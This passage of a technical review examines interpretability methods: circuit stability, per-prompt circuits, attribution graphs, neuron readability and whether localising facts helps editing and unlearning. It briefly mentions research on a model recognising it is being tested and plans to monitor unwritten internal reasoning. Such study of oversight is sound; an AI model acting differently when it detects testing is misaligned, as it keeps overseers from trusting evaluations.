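Resampling had the largest effect, which is odd because a new dataset of the same size should differ from the original by about as much as a resampled copy does. The comparisons may differ in some other way. The low average error for rephrased prompts is partly misleading because it leaves out subject–verb agreement, where errors were around 0.75 in the instruction-tuned Llama model.

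Changing the settings of EAP-IG could alter a circuit almost completely. On the greater-than task in the same Llama model, one version found 28 edges. Another version, which took the median of the scores instead of their sum and used patching instead of mean ablation, found 10. The reported overlap of 0.086 means the two circuits shared only three edges. The circuits' errors were nearly identical, at 0.19 and 0.20.

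This is weaker evidence for many equally good circuits than it appears, because the circuits may have the same error for a less interesting reason. On IOI, the circuits from five of the seven settings had an error of exactly 0.69, even though they ranged from 3 to 12 edges. These circuits disagree with the model on 69% of prompts, so they are not good explanations, and they may share an error because none of them carries the information the task needs. Five of the seven greater-than circuits also had the same error, 0.20. Overlap is also especially volatile for circuits this small. Two six-edge circuits that share four edges have an overlap of only 0.5.

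The results are therefore better evidence that EAP-IG can be unstable than that the models contain many complete circuits. It still makes sense to follow the recommendation to repeat a search on resampled data and report how much the circuit changes, and doing so takes little compute with a gradient-based method.

### Testing a circuit against alternatives

A stable circuit can still be a poor explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that several interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It argues that researchers should test each explanation against specific alternatives.

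Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three common claims about circuits into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, how well the remaining model does on a prompt should be unrelated to how well the full model does.
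- **Minimality:** removing any edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a randomly added path.

Of the six circuits tested, the two in compiled Tracr models behaved as expected. A circuit for repeated sequences in a small transformer passed the independence and minimality tests, and the docstring circuit passed only the minimality test. The IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small failed all three tests.

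A circuit that fails these tests can still be useful. The IOI and greater-than circuits were still more faithful than random circuits with up to 90% of the model's edges. But Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than edges and a fifth of the IOI edges with little change in faithfulness. Some of the surplus IOI edges probably come from the reference list, which connected every head in one class to every head in another.

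A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the data do not show a clear failure, so a small sample can make passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a real failure.

They also found a problem with judging circuits by the damage their removal causes. On IOI and greater-than, replacing only the circuit's values with those from corrupted prompts did more damage than replacing the whole model's values. Zero ablation did not have this effect. A large drop in performance after removal can therefore reflect a conflict between clean and corrupted signals as well as the loss of the circuit's own contribution.

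### What is known about facts

The tests of repeated extraction, EAP-IG's variance and statistical minimality did not include factual recall in a pretrained model. Direct evidence that factual recall is redundant comes mainly from McGrath and colleagues' layer ablations and Hochman and colleagues' finding that most facts had at least one alternative set of layers that worked. Both studies concern layers, so neither shows that a fact has two separate circuits of heads and edges.

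*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), a study of edited facts, infers from self-repair that a model can retrieve a fact through multiple pathways. This may be true, but the ablation results alone are not enough to show it, since some of the repair comes from weaker suppression.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how models represent whether something is alive, which is closer to stored knowledge than IOI is. After removing a circuit with at least 0.85 faithfulness, the researchers ran EAP-IG again on the remaining edges to look for a replacement and found no strong, compact one. A replacement spread over many weak edges could still exist.

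Work on smaller units is beginning to address the question more directly. Earlier research found small sets of neurons that encode the intermediate steps when a model goes from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examines how much of such a set is necessary and whether separate parts of it are each sufficient. It also reports that zero ablation and resampling "disagree completely about the same neurons", so the answer may depend on the ablation method.

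If the additive account of recall is right, we should expect many valid circuits for a fact, at least when researchers score circuits by accuracy. On this account, many components each add a small amount to the right answer's logit, so different circuits can leave out different combinations of them and still rank that answer first. The logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one would be a stricter test, because leaving out any contribution that favors the right answer over the wrong one would lower the score.

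Researchers could repeat the copying experiment on facts by extracting circuits from several samples of capitals and testing each circuit on the other samples. Good transfer would suggest a shared mechanism, as it did for copying, but poor transfer would be harder to interpret. A circuit found with Tirana and Lima might fail on Nairobi because the model recalls that capital in a different way. The model might also recall all three in the same way, with the circuit failing because it lacks the components that store the fact about Nairobi.

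## Which units to score, and whether one circuit covers many facts

Most circuit searches pool scores from many prompts to find one circuit for the task, which favours parts that matter on most prompts. That suits IOI, where the same rule applies to every prompt. Two factual prompts may have less in common, because a model could read out both answers with the same heads but store the facts in different places. The size of the units partly determines whether the pooled circuit includes those places.

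### What pooling removes

Suppose a model knows ten capitals. One MLP block contains ten neurons, each of which adds 3 to the logit difference for one capital and nothing for the others. One attention head adds 1 for every capital.

| Unit | Tirana prompt | Each other prompt | Average over ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron for Tirana | 3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Whole MLP block | 3 | 3 | 3 |

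A search over heads and single neurons with a threshold of 0.5 keeps the head and discards all ten neurons, although one of them supplies three-quarters of the score on each prompt. Each neuron's average score falls further as more facts are added, and the Tirana neuron would average less than 0.02 over the 190 examples in Hanna and colleagues' capital–country dataset. A search over whole MLP blocks keeps the block, so its circuit includes the stored facts but doesn't show that each capital uses a different part of the block.

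Researchers can instead find a separate circuit for each prompt and measure how much these circuits share.

### Six tasks in five models

Li and Subramani did this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about an object's colour, and the easy and hard science questions from the ARC dataset. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3 4B.

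For each task, they ran EAP-IG and RelP on 1,000 prompts and kept the top 10% of units on each prompt. The task circuit contained every unit that appeared in at least half of these per-prompt circuits. They did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the units, and again with single MLP neurons. They then calculated three quantities, using 200 new prompts for the second and third:

- Reuse is the share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task circuit, averaged over prompts.
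- Necessity is the accuracy after zeroing a random set of units minus the accuracy after zeroing the circuit, divided by the full model's accuracy.
- The specificity gap is the drop in accuracy on a task after zeroing its own circuit, minus the average drop after zeroing each of the other five tasks' circuits.

For example, suppose three prompts have the circuits ABCD, ABCE and ABFG. Units A, B and C each appear in at least half of them, so they form the task circuit. They cover three-quarters of the first two circuits and half of the third, which gives a reuse of 67%.

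| | EAP-IG, components | RelP, components | EAP-IG, neurons | RelP, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity (mean) | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap (mean, percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

With EAP-IG, whole-component circuits are similar from prompt to prompt, but zeroing a task's own circuit hurts performance on that task only 0.7 points more than zeroing another task's circuit. In neuron circuits, few neurons recur across prompts, but the recurring ones matter much more to their own task than to others. With mean ablation instead of zeroing, the EAP-IG gap between ablating a task's own circuit and ablating another task's was 1.6 points for components and 36.1 for neurons.

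### Why component circuits look alike

Much of this contrast comes from the MLP blocks. EAP-IG scores them highly, and each model has few of them. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and on average 20 to 24 of the 24 components in its top 10% are MLP blocks. If the method picked 24 of the 26 blocks at random for every prompt, each block would appear in about 92% of the circuits and reuse would be 100%. High reuse in this model is therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

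The same overlap makes a large specificity gap unlikely. The sizes and compositions Li and Subramani report imply that every EAP-IG component circuit contains more than half of its model's MLP blocks. Zeroing that many blocks would probably break most tasks. If zeroing either of two circuits reduces accuracy to zero, the gap between them is zero even if the circuits differ.

The necessity scores have a related problem, because the random set should contain the same mix of heads and MLP blocks as the circuit but share none of them. That is impossible when the circuit contains more than half of the model's MLP blocks. On addition in Llama 3.2 3B, the circuit includes all 28, leaving none for the random set. The random set then probably does too little damage, which makes the circuit look more necessary than it is.

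RelP's circuits in the two Gemma models do leave enough blocks for a matched set, and their necessity averages only 0.11 and 0.08. This might mean that RelP finds less important components, or that EAP-IG's average of 0.56 would fall with a better comparison.

To look past the shared blocks, the researchers split each pair of task circuits into shared and exclusive components and zeroed each part separately. For this test, they included only components that appeared in every prompt's circuit. Zeroing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Zeroing the components exclusive to addition removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For each of the remaining five tasks, including IOI, zeroing the exclusive components hurt other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

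In Llama 3.2 3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head, L15H18, attended strongly to the digits in addition, the true and false terms in Boolean logic and the names in IOI. It may be a general-purpose head for reading the relevant part of a prompt, although attention weights alone do not show what information a head moves. Another of the three heads attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text.

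Reuse can be high even before a model is good at a task. Li and Subramani also followed OLMo-2-1B through training and found that reuse was highest in the first 32 billion of about 4 trillion tokens, when the model was still near chance on addition, the colour question and ARC.

### What recurs in neuron circuits

Neuron circuits are small enough to allow a fair comparison with random neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, the average task circuit has 2,242 neurons, less than 1% of the total. Zeroing a neuron circuit removed about half of a model's accuracy beyond what zeroing random neurons removed. The few neurons that recur across prompts are therefore important on most tasks.

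The difference between algorithmic and factual tasks does not explain the exceptions. Among the algorithmic tasks, the Boolean logic circuits had low necessity whether they were built from components or neurons, and zeroing the IOI neuron circuit left IOI accuracy unchanged. The circuits for the ARC science questions, which test factual knowledge, passed the necessity test.

The task setup is part of the reason. On Boolean logic, four of the five models were right only 57–72% of the time, and guessing between true and false gives about 50%, so ablation had little accuracy to remove. The corrupted ARC prompts only reorder the answer options, so patching traces how the model picks a letter rather than how it recalls the science. RelP's component circuits for ARC overlapped by 0.46 to 0.86 with those for the colour question, which has the same format but requires no science.

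The ARC neuron circuits also seem too general to store the answers. For the harder questions, the circuit in Gemma 2 2B has about 170 neurons. Each ranked in the top 10% on at least half of 1,000 questions about different topics, so it is unlikely to store the answer to any one of them. Zeroing the circuit still removed more than half of the model's accuracy, so a model can need a pooled circuit to do well on a knowledge test even if the circuit doesn't store the knowledge.

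Circuits differed more between attribution methods than between tasks. EAP-IG and RelP component circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Some of the disagreement between methods may come from the direction of patching, because Li and Subramani calculated RelP's gradients at the corrupted prompt alone. EAP-IG also tends to select the same MLP blocks for every task, which raises the overlap between tasks.

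### Two hundred circuits in GPT-2 Large

None of these six tasks directly tests recall of a stored fact. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, where they used EAP-IG to extract a separate 3,000-edge circuit for each of 200 examples in MQuAKE, a dataset of facts and questions that chain them together. Across all 19,900 pairs of circuits in GPT-2 Large, the components overlapped substantially more than random sets of the same sizes. The researchers suggest that circuits found for some facts could serve as starting points for others.

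Circuits for different facts can easily overlap more than random sets would, because a first MLP block that processes every token would appear in nearly every circuit, whatever the prompt. The EAP-IG circuits for addition, IOI and multiple-choice questions also overlap heavily. Comparing circuits for facts about the same relation with circuits for facts about different relations, and both with circuits for prompts that require no recall, would be more informative.

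It is also unclear whether each of these circuits is for a single fact. Zhao and colleagues find each circuit using a prompt that combines two or more facts, such as one asking for the head of state of the country where Fernando Santos is a citizen. Some of the overlap may therefore come from components that combine facts. In one example, they compared the circuit for a two-step chain, from the game *Crysis 2* to its developer, Crytek, and from Crytek to English, with the circuit for the second step alone. The components found only in the two-step circuit were mostly in the middle and late layers.

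### Learned features

Even a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers replace neurons with learned units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a much larger set. Each direction is called a feature and ideally corresponds to one recognisable concept. A transcoder uses features to predict an MLP block's output from its input. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) also predicts contributions to the outputs of all later MLP blocks.

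Li and Subramani repeated their experiment on Gemma 2 2B with SAE features. Average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model, and most of the difference came from addition. The specificity gaps were almost the same, at 28.3% of baseline accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons.

The feature circuits averaged 226 features, about a tenth of the size of the neuron circuits, partly because the researchers kept fewer features than neurons. For each prompt, they kept the top 10% of features with a nonzero score, or roughly 1,000 to 3,000. For neurons, they kept 10% of all those in the model, or about 24,000.

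Pooling features across IOI prompts also left out the ones that select the name. Zeroing the 256 features that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100%. Zeroing each prompt's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, making it at least 160,000 times less likely. The researchers conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts. The heads in the published IOI circuit work for any pair of names, so the same rule can look general when the units are heads and specific to each prompt when they are features.

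The greater-than task shows something similar. In Hanna, Liu and Variengien's study, individual neurons raised later years and lowered earlier ones across many start years. The interpretability company Goodfire later trained a CLT with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small for *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, and examined the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". One of the CLT features was active only when the start year ended in 06 to 14. It raised end years from just after 10 to about 30 and lowered later ones.

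If other features cover other start years in the same way, a search that pools prompts from the whole century would drop most of them. The comparison between years would then resemble a lookup table, even though the task follows a rule. Some features also didn't depend on the start year as expected. The feature that most influenced the answer "18" promoted "62" even when the war began in 1790. Goodfire suggests that looking at one feature in isolation may hide how it works with the others.

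### Attribution graphs

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) to trace how a model answers a prompt. The nodes are the features active on that prompt, the input tokens and the most likely output tokens. Each edge is an estimate of how much one node contributes to another. Because each graph covers a single prompt, no information is lost by pooling across prompts.

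One of their examples asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model has to recall that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin:

1. Features for "Dallas" and "state" activate features for Texas, which the prompt does not mention.
2. Features for "capital" activate others that favour naming a capital city.
3. The Texas features and the "say a capital" features together activate features that raise the logit of "Austin".

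The features for "state", "capital" and "say a capital" could help with any question of this kind, while those for Dallas, Texas and Austin are specific to this one. If a researcher pooled scores over many states, the general features would remain and most of the specific ones would drop out. Patching between Dallas and a city in another state could do the reverse, because the "say a capital" features might cancel out.

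Zhao and colleagues used denoising to look for a similar division among heads in GPT-2 Large. They measured each head's effect on the intermediate answer, which corresponds to Texas, and on the final answer, which corresponds to Austin. Of the 54 heads with a clear effect, 14 mattered mainly for the intermediate answer, 9 mainly for the final answer and 31 for both. The first group tended to be earlier, with a median layer of 23 compared with 31.

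This is consistent with a two-step process but does not establish it, because the researchers measured effects on the intermediate answer with a separate prompt that asked for it directly. A head that helps produce "Texas" when the prompt asks for the state might do nothing when the prompt asks for the state's capital.

### What attribution graphs leave out

An attribution graph takes each head's attention weights as given. An edge through a head can show what the head moved from one token to another, but not why it attended to the first token. On IOI, the graph could show "Mary" reaching the end of the sentence, but not that the S-inhibition heads help keep "John" out. On a factual prompt, it would miss any effect of the question's wording on where heads attend.

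Features also miss part of each activation. Attribution graphs include this remainder as error nodes, which have no interpretation but can have large effects. In Li and Subramani's study, the share of variance the SAEs left unexplained ranged from 6% in the first layer to 53% in a late one. They kept the remainder when they zeroed features, so any information it held about a fact stayed in the model.

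Reconstruction error matters more for rare facts than its average suggests. An SAE or transcoder learns to reproduce activations across a large sample of text, and a fact that appears in only a few sentences contributes little to its training objective. So the graph for a prompt about an obscure athlete might run mostly through error nodes, even if the graph for a prompt about Dallas is easy to read.

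### Circuits made of neurons

Neurons are part of the model, so using them avoids reconstruction error. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than they are. An MLP block expands its input into a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry and projects the result back to the width of the residual stream. The neurons are the entries of the longer vector. Earlier work often scored the coordinates of the block's final output instead, which have no special meaning.

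The researchers compared neurons with output coordinates on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked units with integrated gradients and measured faithfulness with mean ablation. Scoring neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With RelP instead of integrated gradients, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and the neuron circuits were about as small as the SAE ones. Removing those neurons eliminated almost all of the original logit difference.

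Even a small set of neurons can have a complicated graph of connections. When Arora and colleagues traced connections among the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to pass 80% faithfulness. They concede that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

They then repeated the Dallas example in the instruction-tuned version of the model. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by its RelP gradient, and used the sum of the five highest logits as the metric. They had no corrupted prompt to subtract, so neurons that favour capitals in general did not cancel out. RelP treats the attention weights as fixed, so these neuron graphs, like Anthropic's, don't show why the model attends to particular tokens.

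The search found 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Anthropic had found the same six groups using features in a different model. These labels simplify what the neurons do. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas.

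To test the groups, the researchers multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and the changes matched the groups' labels. For instance, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capital of a different state. These results are good evidence that the groups affect the answer, but the researchers chose the multiplier for each group, and some multipliers may push activations far outside their normal range. The 234 neurons they did not select may also contribute to the answer.

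Changing the activation of one neuron in the "say a capital" group was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the dataset's 50 questions. A pooled search might find this neuron because it helps with many facts. The neuron does not identify the state or store the name of its capital, so finding it would explain how the model selects the kind of answer, but not where it stores individual facts.

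### How readable are neurons?

The *Fact Finding* team could not explain the sports lookup neuron by neuron. More recent work at Goodfire gives much more reason for optimism about neurons in general. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only some of its MLP neurons. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of the MLP activations on each forward pass, the language-modelling loss rose by only 2.9%. They also traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and found that most neurons had a single main role.

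AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron. With the description, another model could tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, they undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could undo.

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues that researchers misread the original evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. On this view, a neuron's apparently unrelated roles are usually offshoots of one role. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later also "do it yourself". From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main role in each direction of their activation, and that 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata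 calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how strong an activation must be to count and how broadly one defines a role.

These results weaken the general claim that neurons are unreadable, but they do not yet explain how a model looks up a fact. The 2.9% rise in loss is an average over text in which few tokens depend on a rare fact, so removing weak activations could damage recall without much effect on the average, especially if many small contributions combine to produce the answer. Random text is also an easy contrast, because a description such as "baseball players" could distinguish a neuron's usual passages from random ones without explaining how the neuron recognises Aaron Judge. Tigges and colleagues also trace the earlier neurons that drive each neuron, so their method could be tried on the sports lookup.

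### Changing priorities at the laboratories

Two of the teams that developed these methods have moved away from trying to explain whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a shift at Google DeepMind from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda supports the change by citing Anthropic's research on whether a Claude model recognises that it is being tested, in which adding a vector to the model's activations worked better than more complex methods.

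Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change in 2026. Its main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but it now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so the team wants ways to monitor their internal activations directly. It also investigates why models have behaved in unwanted ways.

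These decisions conflict less with Goodfire's findings than they might seem to. Lindsey's reasons are about what safety work needs soon, and a team could accept that most neurons have readable roles and still choose faster methods. Monitoring a model for a particular kind of reasoning also doesn't require a complete circuit for every fact it has learned.

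## Whether locating a fact shows where to edit it

If patching finds where a model stores a fact, changing the weights there should be a good way to change the fact. Editing therefore offers an independent check on localisation. The first results seemed to support localisation, but later work found that edits also succeed in places where patching finds little sign of the fact. An edit can therefore change the model's answer without changing the weights that store the fact.

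### The ROME edit

Based on causal tracing, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP blocks retrieve facts at the subject's last token. They designed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to test this. If they were right, changing the weights of one block should change a fact the model states, for example so that it says the Space Needle is in Paris.

ROME changes only the second of the block's two weight matrices, W, which turns the neurons' activations into the block's output. It treats W as a memory that maps keys to values. The key for a subject is the vector of neuron activations at its last token, and the value is the output that W produces from it. The edit has three steps:

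1. **Find the key, k\*.** Run the model on "Space Needle" after 50 short random texts, and average the neuron activations at the last token of the name.
2. **Find the value, v\*.** Use gradient descent to search for a block output that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing what it predicts after "Space Needle is a".
3. **Change W.** Make it map k\* to v\* while disturbing other stored pairs as little as possible.

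The third step has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

C describes how the neurons' activations vary together in Wikipedia text. The added matrix has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same vector. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this property to identify which layer someone has edited. For another subject with key k, the edit shifts the block's output by

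(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The fraction is 1 for the Space Needle itself. If it is 0.05 for the Eiffel Tower, the output for the Eiffel Tower shifts by only 5% as much as the output for the Space Needle.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements for a model to adopt. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more likely than the old one on all the edited prompts and on 96% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, the model still preferred the right answer 75% of the time, down from 78% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reduced that figure to 40%.

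The researchers tried the edit at every combination of layer and token position. It worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, and generalised best at layer 18. This matched the causal tracing results, which they took as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts. But step 2 of the edit searches for any vector that makes later layers output "Paris". A successful edit shows that those layers respond to such a vector, and they might do so even if the original fact came from another block.

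### Do traces predict where edits work?

The tracing and editing results that matched were also averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether the match holds for individual facts. If tracing locates the Space Needle's city in layer 6 and another landmark's city in layer 17, an edit to layer 6 should work better for the Space Needle than for the other landmark.

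"Does Localization Inform Editing?" (Hase et al., 2023) uses 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, it traces the effect of restoring five neighbouring MLP layers, then uses ROME to insert a false answer by editing one layer at a time, at nine depths from the first layer to the last. It measures success by the rewrite score, which is the rise in the false answer's probability divided by the largest rise possible. If the probability goes from 0.2 to 0.9, the score is 0.7/0.8, or 0.875.

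In GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer ROME edits by default, and close to zero at most other layers. Across all layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite score, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer raised the explained variance only to 94.8%.

ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. The 94.7% figure probably mostly reflects the difference between the last layer and the rest. Tracing was still a poor guide on paraphrases, where scores were less saturated. The layer alone explained only 27.9% of the variance there, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%.

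Hase and colleagues then changed the goal of the edit to bring it closer to what tracing measures. They tried each goal with ROME, MEMIT (a related method that spreads the edit over five layers), and constrained fine-tuning of one or five layers. The last column shows the most that tracing added to the variance explained by layer alone.

| Editing problem | Goal for "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" | Largest gain from tracing (percentage points) |
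|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Answer "Sweden" | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Give the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" unlikely | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Answer "Spain" even when noise hides the subject | 3.2 |

Causal tracing helped most with fact forcing, which has little practical use but uses the same noisy input and has the same goal as tracing. It is more surprising that tracing helped less with erasure, since knowing where a fact is stored should help most with removing it.

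Noise in the traces does not easily explain these results. Hase and colleagues got the same result when they located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero, which involves no noisy inputs. They also got it with GPT-2 XL and with a second dataset. The layer at which a trace peaks depends on how many layers are restored together. Windows near either end of the model are cut short, so wider windows tend to move the peak towards the middle layers. But the results were nearly identical with windows of five and ten layers.

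### Overriding a fact

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that accumulates in others. Suppose block 5 adds 4 to the logit of "Paris" whenever the prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower. Tracing would correctly identify block 5, but an edit that makes block 12 add 10 to the logit of "Rome" would change the answer even though block 5 still supplies "Paris". The LessWrong post *But is it really in Rome?* reports a sign of this. After a ROME edit, the model is more likely to bring up Rome when the Eiffel Tower is mentioned than it had been to bring up Paris.

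If an edit only overrides a fact, the old answer should sometimes return. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct and then put extra text before the prompt. A model edited to name a new US president might go back to Joe Biden after the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" After a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, models edited with ROME gave that answer 55% of the time. Models edited with AlphaEdit, a newer method that tries to protect other facts, did so 73% of the time.

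These rates overstate how often edits fail in ordinary use, because the researchers built the test set from cases that had shown the problem. The extra text also names the old answer, so the model might be copying it. Just repeating the old answer before the prompt brought it back in 62% of the ROME cases. Xie and colleagues found that the new answer still ranked ahead of the old one at the subject's last token in the earlier layers, and that attention heads in later layers brought the old one back. Copying would explain this as well as a surviving memory would. Naming a different wrong president in the extra text would help distinguish the two explanations.

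*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) gives stronger evidence that editing a model reveals little about where a behavior is located. The paper starts from earlier work that used classifiers to pick 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B. Adding a simple vector to those heads made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same to random heads usually had no noticeable effect. This looked like good evidence that the chosen heads had a special role in truthfulness.

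The difference disappeared when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Random sets often worked as well as the chosen one, and both did nearly as well as training the output weights of all the heads. Of 24 heads picked at random, five each matched that result alone, and none of the five had scored well with the classifiers. A location can therefore look special only because the edit is too crude to work elsewhere. Truthfulness is a general tendency, and a specific stored fact might offer fewer places to intervene. But ROME's success at nearly every layer of GPT-J suggests that facts can also be edited in many places.

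### Where a fact passes and where it is stored

A component can affect a model's recall of a fact without storing that fact. Restoring a component's output shows that the output carries information the model uses, but the component may have received that information from elsewhere in the model. For example, an attention head that moves "basketball" from an athlete's name to the end of the prompt can have a large patching effect even if the sport is stored in earlier MLP blocks.

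Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that this explains why localisation has seemed useless for editing. They fine-tuned only selected components of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to associate 16 or 64 athletes with a false sport. They chose one set of components by causal tracing. Another set contained the MLP layers that look up the sport, which they located by finding where a classifier's accuracy at reading the sport rises quickly. Both sets had the same number of trainable weights.

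The lookup edits held up better when the researchers changed the question format. In multiple-choice questions, models with edited lookup layers gave the new sport more often than the other models did, by a margin of more than 40%. The researchers also retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. This recovered about 20% of the forgotten sports after lookup edits, but up to 63% after edits guided by causal tracing. Classifiers could still identify the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of the tracing-guided models, so those edits had left the stored fact largely intact.

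The classifier result is partly circular, because Guo and colleagues also used classifiers to choose the lookup layers. The multiple-choice and retraining results don't have this problem, but they are less general. When the edit changed every player of one sport to golf, most selections did about equally well, and on CounterFact the old answers were so hard to relearn that no selection did clearly better than the others.

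Patching can find more than extraction. CounterFact's answers are too varied for a simple classifier, so Guo and colleagues used path patching instead. They first found the components that write the answer directly to the logits, then searched for the MLP blocks that act through those components. Edits to these blocks also held up better under multiple-choice questions and paraphrases. What a search measures seems to matter more than whether it uses patching, since a standard search measures only the final answer.

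Guo and colleagues' result is compatible with Hase and colleagues' because the two studies measure success differently. Hase and colleagues mainly test whether the model gives the new answer, which an edit can achieve by overriding the old fact without removing it. Guo and colleagues use retraining to test whether the old fact is still available. If where a fact is stored matters mainly for removing it, testing for the new answer would not show that storage matters.

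### When researchers choose where to store the fact

The match may also be poor because whole layers are too coarse a unit, since a fact might occupy a small part of each of several layers. Hase and colleagues partly tested this with 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Tracing still added only 0.2 percentage points to the variance explained, but this test could not show whether finer units would do better.

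In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) chose in advance which weights would store each fact, so they didn't have to find them. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, whom they divided into groups. Training on each group's details could update only that group's own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then applied unlearning methods to remove some of the details and used AUC to measure how well the resulting weight changes picked out the storage weights.

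For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, had an AUC of only 0.515, barely better than chance. An "oracle" method, for which the researchers specified the weights to change, had an AUC of 0.915, yet SimNPO suppressed the addresses almost as well. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on other people's details and prompted them again, the oracle's models leaked the fewest addresses. This supports the view that a model can stop giving an answer without losing the stored information, and that changing the right weights makes removal more lasting.

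The low AUCs are weaker evidence against localization methods than they appear. Boglioni and colleagues scattered each group's storage evenly across the model, so a method that selects whole layers has no correct layer to find. A fact learned in ordinary training may be less scattered. The oracle also used a different training objective from SimNPO, so its advantage may not come entirely from location. The two were equally resistant for phone numbers and driving licences.

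Other researchers have reached less favourable conclusions about localised unlearning. Boglioni and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hwiyeong Lee and colleagues that found successful unlearning did not depend on targeting the parameters that localisation methods select. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats localisation as one input to deciding which weights to update, and asks whether the selection of weights should change during unlearning.

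### Editing along a circuit

A model should also be able to combine an edited fact with other facts. If an edit changes Fernando Santos's citizenship, the model's answer about the head of state of Santos's country should change too. Models edited with ROME often fail at this. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-2 Large models edited with ROME answered 53% of direct questions about the new fact correctly, but only 15% of questions that combined it with other facts.

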